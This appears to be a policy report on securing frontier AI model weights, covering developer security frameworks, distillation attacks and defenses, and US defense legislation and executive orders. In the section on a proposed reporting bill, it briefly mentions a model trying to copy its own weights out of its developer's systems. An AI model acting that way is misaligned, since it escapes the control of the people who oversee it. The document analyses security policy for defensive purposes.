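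**Google.** Google DeepMind published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* on April 17, 2026. Google now aims for what it calls Security Level 2+ against the risk that people misuse its models. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as RAND's Level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state, so the commitment probably does not cover foreign intelligence services. The analysis welcomes the higher standard but finds the new governance section thin, because Google still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

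**xAI.** The company claims the widest protection but gives the least detail. In its June 30 framework, xAI (2026) commits to maintaining a documented "Security Goal" that covers sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, insiders, and state-sponsored attackers. It names no group of attackers as excluded. The measures it lists include encrypted weights, role-based access, and real-time monitoring for unauthorized transfers.

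xAI bases its security on NIST SP 800-171, the standard for defense contractors' unclassified computers. The Defense Department itself asks for more than this when it expects more capable attackers, so following the standard is weak evidence that xAI could stop a state. The company also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. This gives xAI a regular outside check, though such an evaluation would not normally imitate a state's attack.

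### A classified enclave and a commercial cluster

A classified enclave is a closed set of computers that the government has approved to handle secrets. A training cluster is a large group of linked chips that a developer uses to train its models. The table compares the security rules for an enclave with the developers' descriptions of their commercial systems. Cells marked "Inference" are based wholly or partly on how such sites usually work.

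| | Classified enclave | Commercial training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | A clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | Access levels set by the company; Anthropic planned several, along with an insider-threat program |
| Network connection | No public internet, only approved government circuits | Inference: connected to the internet through controlled points |
| Physical access | Approved rooms and dedicated computers | Inference: guards and badge checks, run by the developer or its cloud provider |
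| Removable media | Inference: staff scan drives on arrival and keep any that have touched a classified computer | Inference: company policy decides, and may allow only approved devices |
| Monitoring | An insider-threat program for cleared staff. Inference: security staff also review records of computer use | Central records and alerts for unusual access; SecurityWeek also describes checks on OpenAI's models |
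| Outside inspection | Government officials authorize the computers and can inspect a contractor's site unannounced | Inference: no routine government inspection; xAI has outside SOC 2 evaluations |

Network isolation makes the biggest difference. A hacker abroad cannot reach an air-gapped computer without help from an insider or a device that crosses the gap. A developer could hardly isolate all its commercial computers this way, because its researchers run experiments on them every day and its customers need answers over the internet.

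Developers therefore try to make the weights slow to remove. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems per second. The limit is not public, but a one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. A longer transfer gives security staff more time to notice it, although a thief might split the file among many connections or disguise it as ordinary traffic.

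Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to the weights, allows only approved software to run on certain machines, and makes staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. These are among the ten controls listed in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, the two-person rule has exceptions.

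Some of these measures suit model weights better than an enclave's rules do. An administrator with a clearance and a need to know could copy a classified file alone, while Anthropic's rule should require a second person's consent. Clearances have also failed to stop insiders such as Edward Snowden, who took files from the NSA in 2013. The enclave is still the harder target for a foreign government, mainly because it is isolated.

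Anthropic expects its commercial weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, and it thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defenses.

### Does classified work improve security elsewhere in the company?

Classified work could improve a developer's commercial security in several ways. The government might brief the company's staff on how foreign spies steal technology, and security officers hired for government contracts might advise the teams that train models. The company could extend its insider-threat program to everyone who can access the weights. A large customer could also demand better protection.

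Secrecy limits the first of these. A cleared officer who learns from a briefing that foreign spies are exploiting a flaw in network equipment cannot tell uncleared engineers about it. She could recommend replacing the equipment without saying why, but her colleagues might not agree to an expensive change without knowing the reason.

Anthropic's plans are the closest thing to evidence that security practices have spread. In October 2024, Anthropic listed measures that would be familiar in a government security office: internal clearance levels, compartments for sensitive research, and sweeps for hidden listening devices. It was advertising for a facility security officer at about the same time. But Anthropic presented the measures as preparation for more dangerous models and did not mention government contracts. The methods may instead have come from employees who learned them in earlier jobs.

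Later changes don't clearly show that classified work led companies to strengthen their security either. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude more insiders two months after the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, so having a new classified customer did not prevent the change. Google raised its standard ten days before it signed its classified agreement, but linked the change to the risk of misuse. xAI may have chosen NIST SP 800-171 to satisfy the Pentagon, but its framework gives no reason for the choice, and any company can adopt the standard.

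Outside grades don't show a benefit either. In July 2026, five months after xAI's classified agreement, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh. Anthropic came first. The grades cover safety as a whole, so a company's security could have improved while its grade fell. The reviewers also named the industry's move into military AI as an emerging risk, so they did not treat defense work as a sign of good safety practice.

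An improvement is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Measuring it would require knowing who could copy the weights, and how test break-ins went, both before and after a company began classified work. Developers rarely publish such details.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy many of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model thousands of tasks through the public interface, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are especially useful if they include the reasoning, because the rival's model can then learn the method as well as the result. The rival's model will have different weights but may perform almost as well on the kinds of task it was trained on.

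Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distill those models without permission, because the competitors avoid much of the cost of the original research. xAI says that training on reasoning can quickly reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power, and that it has measures against large-scale copying.

Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve another model at coding, hacking or biology. That is little traffic for a commercial service. A hundred accounts could reach that number by completing a hundred tasks each, and none would need to look different from a busy customer's account.

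Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 through August 2026, including illicit distillation. The report can include only campaigns Anthropic noticed, so it does not show how common such campaigns are.

Anthropic's main defense is to hide useful detail from anyone trying to copy its models. Since Claude Opus 4, users have by default seen a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. A newer defense covers the notes a model writes between steps of a longer task, such as an explanation of why it is about to run a program. If a note is between 50 and 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), a smaller model shortens it before the user sees it.

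Anthropic tested these defenses by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its own service, as a copier would. The defenses clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The post also says they applied only to one model, Claude Fable 5. That limit probably refers to the newer defense, since the summaries of reasoning are older.

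A facility clearance does not prevent distillation. Moving every copy of the weights into a classified enclave wouldn't prevent it either if the developer still sold the model's answers to the public. The copy on an air-gapped network is much harder to distill because only approved users can send it tasks. For a commercial service, the developer has to identify suspicious customers or make the answers less useful to them, and the second approach also withholds detail from honest customers.

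Better defenses against distillation could also make the weights a more attractive target. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal them to grow as it checks customers more closely and reveals less of its models' reasoning. A thief with the weights could run the model without those restrictions.

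## What would bring weights and training under government protection?

In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy, Congress ordered the Department of Defense to write security rules that could cover a commercial model's weights. Other plans would move computers to guarded sites, offer developers optional help, or require them to report thefts. None of them would classify the weights.

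| Route | What it could cover | Who must agree | Status in late November 2026 | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security conditions in defense contracts | Base weights, training data, code and methods, and perhaps the staff who handle them | The department writes the rules, and each developer decides whether to sell on those terms | Required by law since December 2025; unclear whether the rules exist yet | Compliance, and perhaps slower development |
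| A duty to report stolen weights | Theft of weights, tampering with training, and foreign approaches to staff | Congress and the President | A bill in a Senate committee | Investigations and many reports |
| Training or hosting at guarded sites | Whatever a developer trains or keeps there, and the people who enter | Congress for the money, the department and the developer | Money requested and plans proposed | New data centers and restricted access for researchers |
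| Voluntary testing and advice | Models that a developer submits, and any advice it follows | The developer and the agencies | Testing set up under an order of June 2026 | Staff time and up to 30 days of early government access |

### A security condition in defense contracts

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the defense secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The secretary must then amend the defense purchasing rules, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework.

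The law defines the protected technology as any AI system the department acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, model weights, training data, development methods and evaluation software. Most current rules protect a contractor's computers because they hold government information. Under section 1513, the level of protection would instead depend on the harm that could result if someone stole the technology or tampered with it.

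The definition probably includes base weights, since a government variant starts as a copy of the base model. But a developer could argue that the department acquired only one licensed copy, and that the copies serving the public belong to a different system. Another part of section 1513 supports this narrower reading by describing the framework as covering AI systems "of the Department of Defense". The department could settle the question when it writes the rules.

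The framework must deal with theft, accidental exposure, tampering, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts and insider threats. The insider item mentions only the department's own workforce, so the law does not clearly require a developer's researchers to be vetted. But the list is not exhaustive, and rules against theft would be weak if they did not cover the people who can copy the weights.

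The top tier of rules, for the most capable models, would require contractors to provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. For a commercial training cluster, this could mean isolated networks and government-style vetting, far more than the four developers now promise. But the law also calls for narrowly tailored rules and requires the secretary to weigh the downside of slowing AI development, so an official who wanted light rules could justify them from the same text.

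Section 1513 applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under "a contract or other agreement" with the department. The words "or other agreement" matter because the 2025 awards were other transaction agreements, which leave out most standard security clauses unless the two sides add them. The rules might still not cover a developer that only licensed its model to a cloud company holding the defense contract, or a parent company that trains the models if only its subsidiary signed. The department could close both gaps by requiring contractors to impose the same terms on their suppliers and parent companies.

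The law sets no deadline for the framework. Its only deadline is for a status report to Congress's defense committees, which was due within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. In April the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described section 1513 as an instruction to develop requirements and mentioned no finished ones. It is unclear from public sources whether the department has issued any since.

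Lawfare, a national security publication, wrote that the standards "will become requirements for all relevant procurement contracts". Congress intended this, but the department must first change its purchasing rules, and it has a backlog of such changes, so even a finished framework could take many months to reach a contract. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House wants a special team to work through the backlog.

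The department may enforce the framework through CMMC, its certification program for contractors' cybersecurity. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* presents this as an instruction from Congress, although the law requires it only "to the maximum extent feasible". CMMC assessments now focus on systems that hold the government's unclassified information, so the department would have to extend them to the computers that store and train models.

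The law contains no public estimate of the cost. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed grants to help small businesses and new defense suppliers pay for CMMC Level 2, which suggests that the existing requirements are already a burden for them. Protecting a large training cluster to the standard of a national security system would presumably cost far more.

A neighboring provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), has firmer dates but less bearing on commercial weights. It gave the department 180 days to write a security policy for its own AI systems and required a report by August 31, 2026. The policy must address poisoned data, unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. It could improve the protection of a model's copy on a military network, but it would not change the protection of the developer's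 own copies.

### What the 2027 defense bills would add

The House passed its version of the 2027 act on July 22 by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to pass a vote to begin debate on its own version. On November 17, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate a final text. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expects that text and the defense budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the current Congress does not finish by early January, both bills lapse and the next Congress has to start again.

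The committees' summaries of the AI provisions do not mention a successor to section 1513. The closest provision, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities that arise in the development, testing, purchase or use of AI "within the Department of Defense". Development could include training, but "within the Department of Defense" suggests the program would not extend to the commercial data center where a model was trained. The same bill would speed up the department's approval of new models for its own platforms, and the Senate committee wants security standards for AI agents used across the department.

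Field also lists a provision, apparently from the Senate, that would stop contractors from training commercial models on government data without permission. This would protect the government's information from misuse by a developer, but it wouldn't protect the developer's weights from theft. The House bill would limit the standard clauses that apply to commercial products, which would reduce the conditions on companies that sell them, whereas section 1513 would add conditions.

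Another House provision would give the government "government purpose rights" in all software under a contract or other agreement, unless the contractor proved it was entitled to tighter limits. These rights let the government use software for its own purposes and share it with other contractors. If weights counted as software, the provision could strengthen the government's claim to control a variant, but it could also give more contractors copies. The Senate version would apply only to noncommercial products.

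### A duty to report stolen weights

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill on June 2 that deals with commercial weights more directly. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), any company that develops or provides a frontier model for the department would have to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The department would have to include this duty in new agreements and add it to existing ones within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

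The reporting duty covers models that the contractor "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided", whether or not the stolen copy was on a government system. A developer would therefore have to report an ordinary criminal theft of a base model from a commercial data center, which the clearance rules may not require. The developer would report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The department would pass the report to the NSA and others and tell Congress within seven days.

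Other events that would have to be reported within 72 hours include tampering with training data, a foreign adversary's attempt to recruit an employee, and a model's attempt to copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. "Material vulnerabilities" related to the theft of weights also fall under the 72-hour deadline, but a flaw that could let someone extract a model falls under a seven-day deadline. Many software flaws would fit both descriptions, so the department would have to explain the difference in its guidance.

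A reporting duty cannot stop a theft, and a developer with poor monitoring may never discover one. It would apply only to companies that supply the department with a model the secretary has designated as a frontier model, although those companies would have to report incidents involving any of their models. Still, the reports would give the government a regular account of how often people try to steal these models and how they do it, which it now lacks. Most of the work would fall to developers, who would have to investigate incidents quickly and might file many reports about minor flaws.

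The bill's chances are hard to judge. In the published version, it was still before the Senate Armed Services Committee. It also limits autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the administration fought Anthropic over similar limits, so it would probably oppose the bill even if it accepted the reporting duty. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Gillibrand would have to reintroduce the bill, and President Trump could veto it.

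### Training or hosting at guarded sites

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended technical standards for high-security data centers that military and intelligence agencies would use. It also recommended that agencies work with American AI developers to protect the developers' technology from hackers and insider threats. These were recommendations to the government, so they imposed no duty on the companies.

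The later measures on data centers mainly serve the government's own use of AI. The 2026 act created a task force to set up AI "sandboxes", which the Congressional Research Service describes as isolated computing environments for experiments, training and development. The administration then asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than 57 times the combined ceiling of the four developers' 2025 awards.

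Congress may never approve the $46 billion. It was part of a $350 billion request that the administration wanted to pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans have until early January to use that procedure before they lose control of Congress. Senate appropriators have moved some of the request into the ordinary budget, but MeriTalk does not list the AI infrastructure among those items.

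A proposal in the Senate's 2027 bill could do more to protect commercial weights. It would require the department to plan for private data centers on military bases, where a developer might train its models. The base's fence and guards would make it harder to steal a drive or plant a device, but they would do little against a hacker if the data center remained connected to the developer's ordinary network.

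The benefit would also depend on where the developer kept the weights after training. If it trained a base model on an isolated site and then copied the weights to ten commercial data centers, the site would protect them only until the copying began. That could still be worthwhile, because an unreleased model may be more capable than anything a rival has and sabotage during training would become harder. To protect the weights after release, the developer would have to serve the public from similarly guarded sites, which could not be fully air-gapped because they would need connections to customers.

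Much of the burden would fall on researchers, who change code, start experiments and examine results every day. On an isolated site, each of these could require a visit or an approved transfer. The military would also decide who could enter. If it admitted only people with clearances, most of a developer's staff would have to wait for a clearance or work elsewhere, and many who are not US citizens could not enter.

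### Voluntary testing and advice

On June 2, 2026, the day Gillibrand introduced her bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a policy of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of its instructions requires developers to secure their weights.

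The order's main provision on developers sets up a system for testing models' hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests, which the director of the NSA uses to decide whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not specify whether developers would hand over the weights or let officials use the model on the developer's servers.

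The order mentions weight security only in the conditions for this access, which must include appropriate protection against hackers, insiders and disclosure. These conditions would protect what a developer shares with the government, but would not change how the developer guards the original. The order also creates a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes repairs, which could benefit a developer as they would any other company.

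The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not include every frontier developer. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the new testing as voluntary and run by the NSA.

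The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that the order could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight of how companies develop models. This is possible because agencies will learn which models are dangerous and build working relationships with the companies. But the order bars the use of its testing provisions to create mandatory licenses, so a binding duty would need a different legal basis.

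Section 6601 of the 2026 defense act offers developers more relevant help by directing the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The agency knows how foreign intelligence services attack American networks, and it could use the guidance to share some of that knowledge with people without clearances. The guidance could cover base weights, training and staff. Developers don't have to follow it, though a purchasing rule under section 1513 could later make parts of it compulsory.

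Developers could also learn from each other. An amendment to the Senate's 2027 bill covers "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks". It defines the antitrust laws, so it is probably meant to let competitors share information about attacks without risking a lawsuit. The Senate had not voted on the amendment when the Congressional Record printed it.

### The study ordered in October

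The advisory board study that Emil Michael ordered on October 27 is about getting commercial products into classified networks. MeriTalk reports that the study will examine what physical facilities vendors need, how they could access customers' data on those networks, and whether the purchasing rules suit commercial services. It will also look at barriers for small companies and the management of AI models.

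MeriTalk's account of the memo does not mention how developers protect their own weights or training. The study appears to cover the facilities that vendors need for classified work. A board that examines "AI model management" might ask where a model came from and who could have altered it, but Michael described the purpose as faster buying and engineering. The study is therefore more likely to recommend removing obstacles for developers than adding duties.

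Michael set a deadline of November 26 for the board to begin, and it has up to 12 months to finish unless it gets an extension. Separately, the Senate's 2027 bill would direct the same board to study commercial software on classified networks. Any changes to the purchasing rules would come after the board reports, probably not before 2028.

### The case for more protection

Supporters' first argument is that foreign states could steal the weights. Congress accepted this concern when it ordered the NSA guidance, and Gillibrand's bill names foreign adversaries and compromised employees as threats. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counts section 1513 among its successes. Anthropic also recommends stronger security for the most dangerous models than it has itself committed to.

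The military's dependence on these models strengthens the case for government protection. The department took more than seven months to remove Claude, so it would struggle to replace a model quickly if it learned that a spy had tampered with the training. The government has also warned that Anthropic could poison a future version of its model, which is a reason to check how the remaining suppliers train theirs.

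A purchasing condition suits this argument well. The government would be asking for security in a product it pays for, as it does with aircraft parts, and a company that disliked the terms could decline the contract. But the developers' commercial business is much larger than their known defense income. If the rules cost more than the contracts are worth, a developer might give up the contracts and not change how it protects its weights.

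### The case against it

The administration generally holds that regulation should not slow American AI companies, and Trump's order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but delayed it after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks. It is unclear from these reports whether the broader version would have protected weights, but a binding rule might meet similar resistance.

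Critics can also argue that strict rules would exclude researchers. Many leading AI companies employ foreign nationals, as Anthropic argued in court. If the top tier of section 1513 copied the clearance system, those employees could lose access to the work they were hired for. Some might leave for foreign competitors, taking knowledge as useful as the weights. Their American colleagues could wait months for clearances.

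A developer could avoid much of this harm by restricting who may copy the weights while letting people of any nationality keep working, since researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to download it. This would protect the weights better than the company's training methods, which researchers would still know. Whether that is enough depends on whether the government thinks a rival needs the weights or the methods more.

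Costly rules could also leave the department with fewer suppliers, because fixed costs favor large companies. If, hypothetically, the required security cost every developer $500 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a developer with $50 billion in sales and half from one with $1 billion. Michael has called reliance on one supplier irresponsible, so he would have reason to resist rules that only the largest developers could afford. Section 1513 allows lighter requirements for less capable models, which would help smaller companies until their models caught up.

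The objection about government leverage has become stronger since the dispute with Anthropic, in which a federal court in California found that the administration had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. If the department could decide whether a developer's data centers were secure enough, it would have another way to punish a supplier that refused its terms. Published standards, outside assessors and a right of appeal would reduce this danger but not remove it, because the federal appeals court in Washington gave the defense secretary wide discretion over similar risks.

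The weights of open models, such as those that Nvidia and Reflection work on, are public, so guarding them against theft is pointless. The military still needs to know that nobody poisoned the training data or replaced the model file before installation. Section 1513 covers tampering as well as theft, so the department could require checks on how a company trained an open model without requiring it to keep the weights secret.
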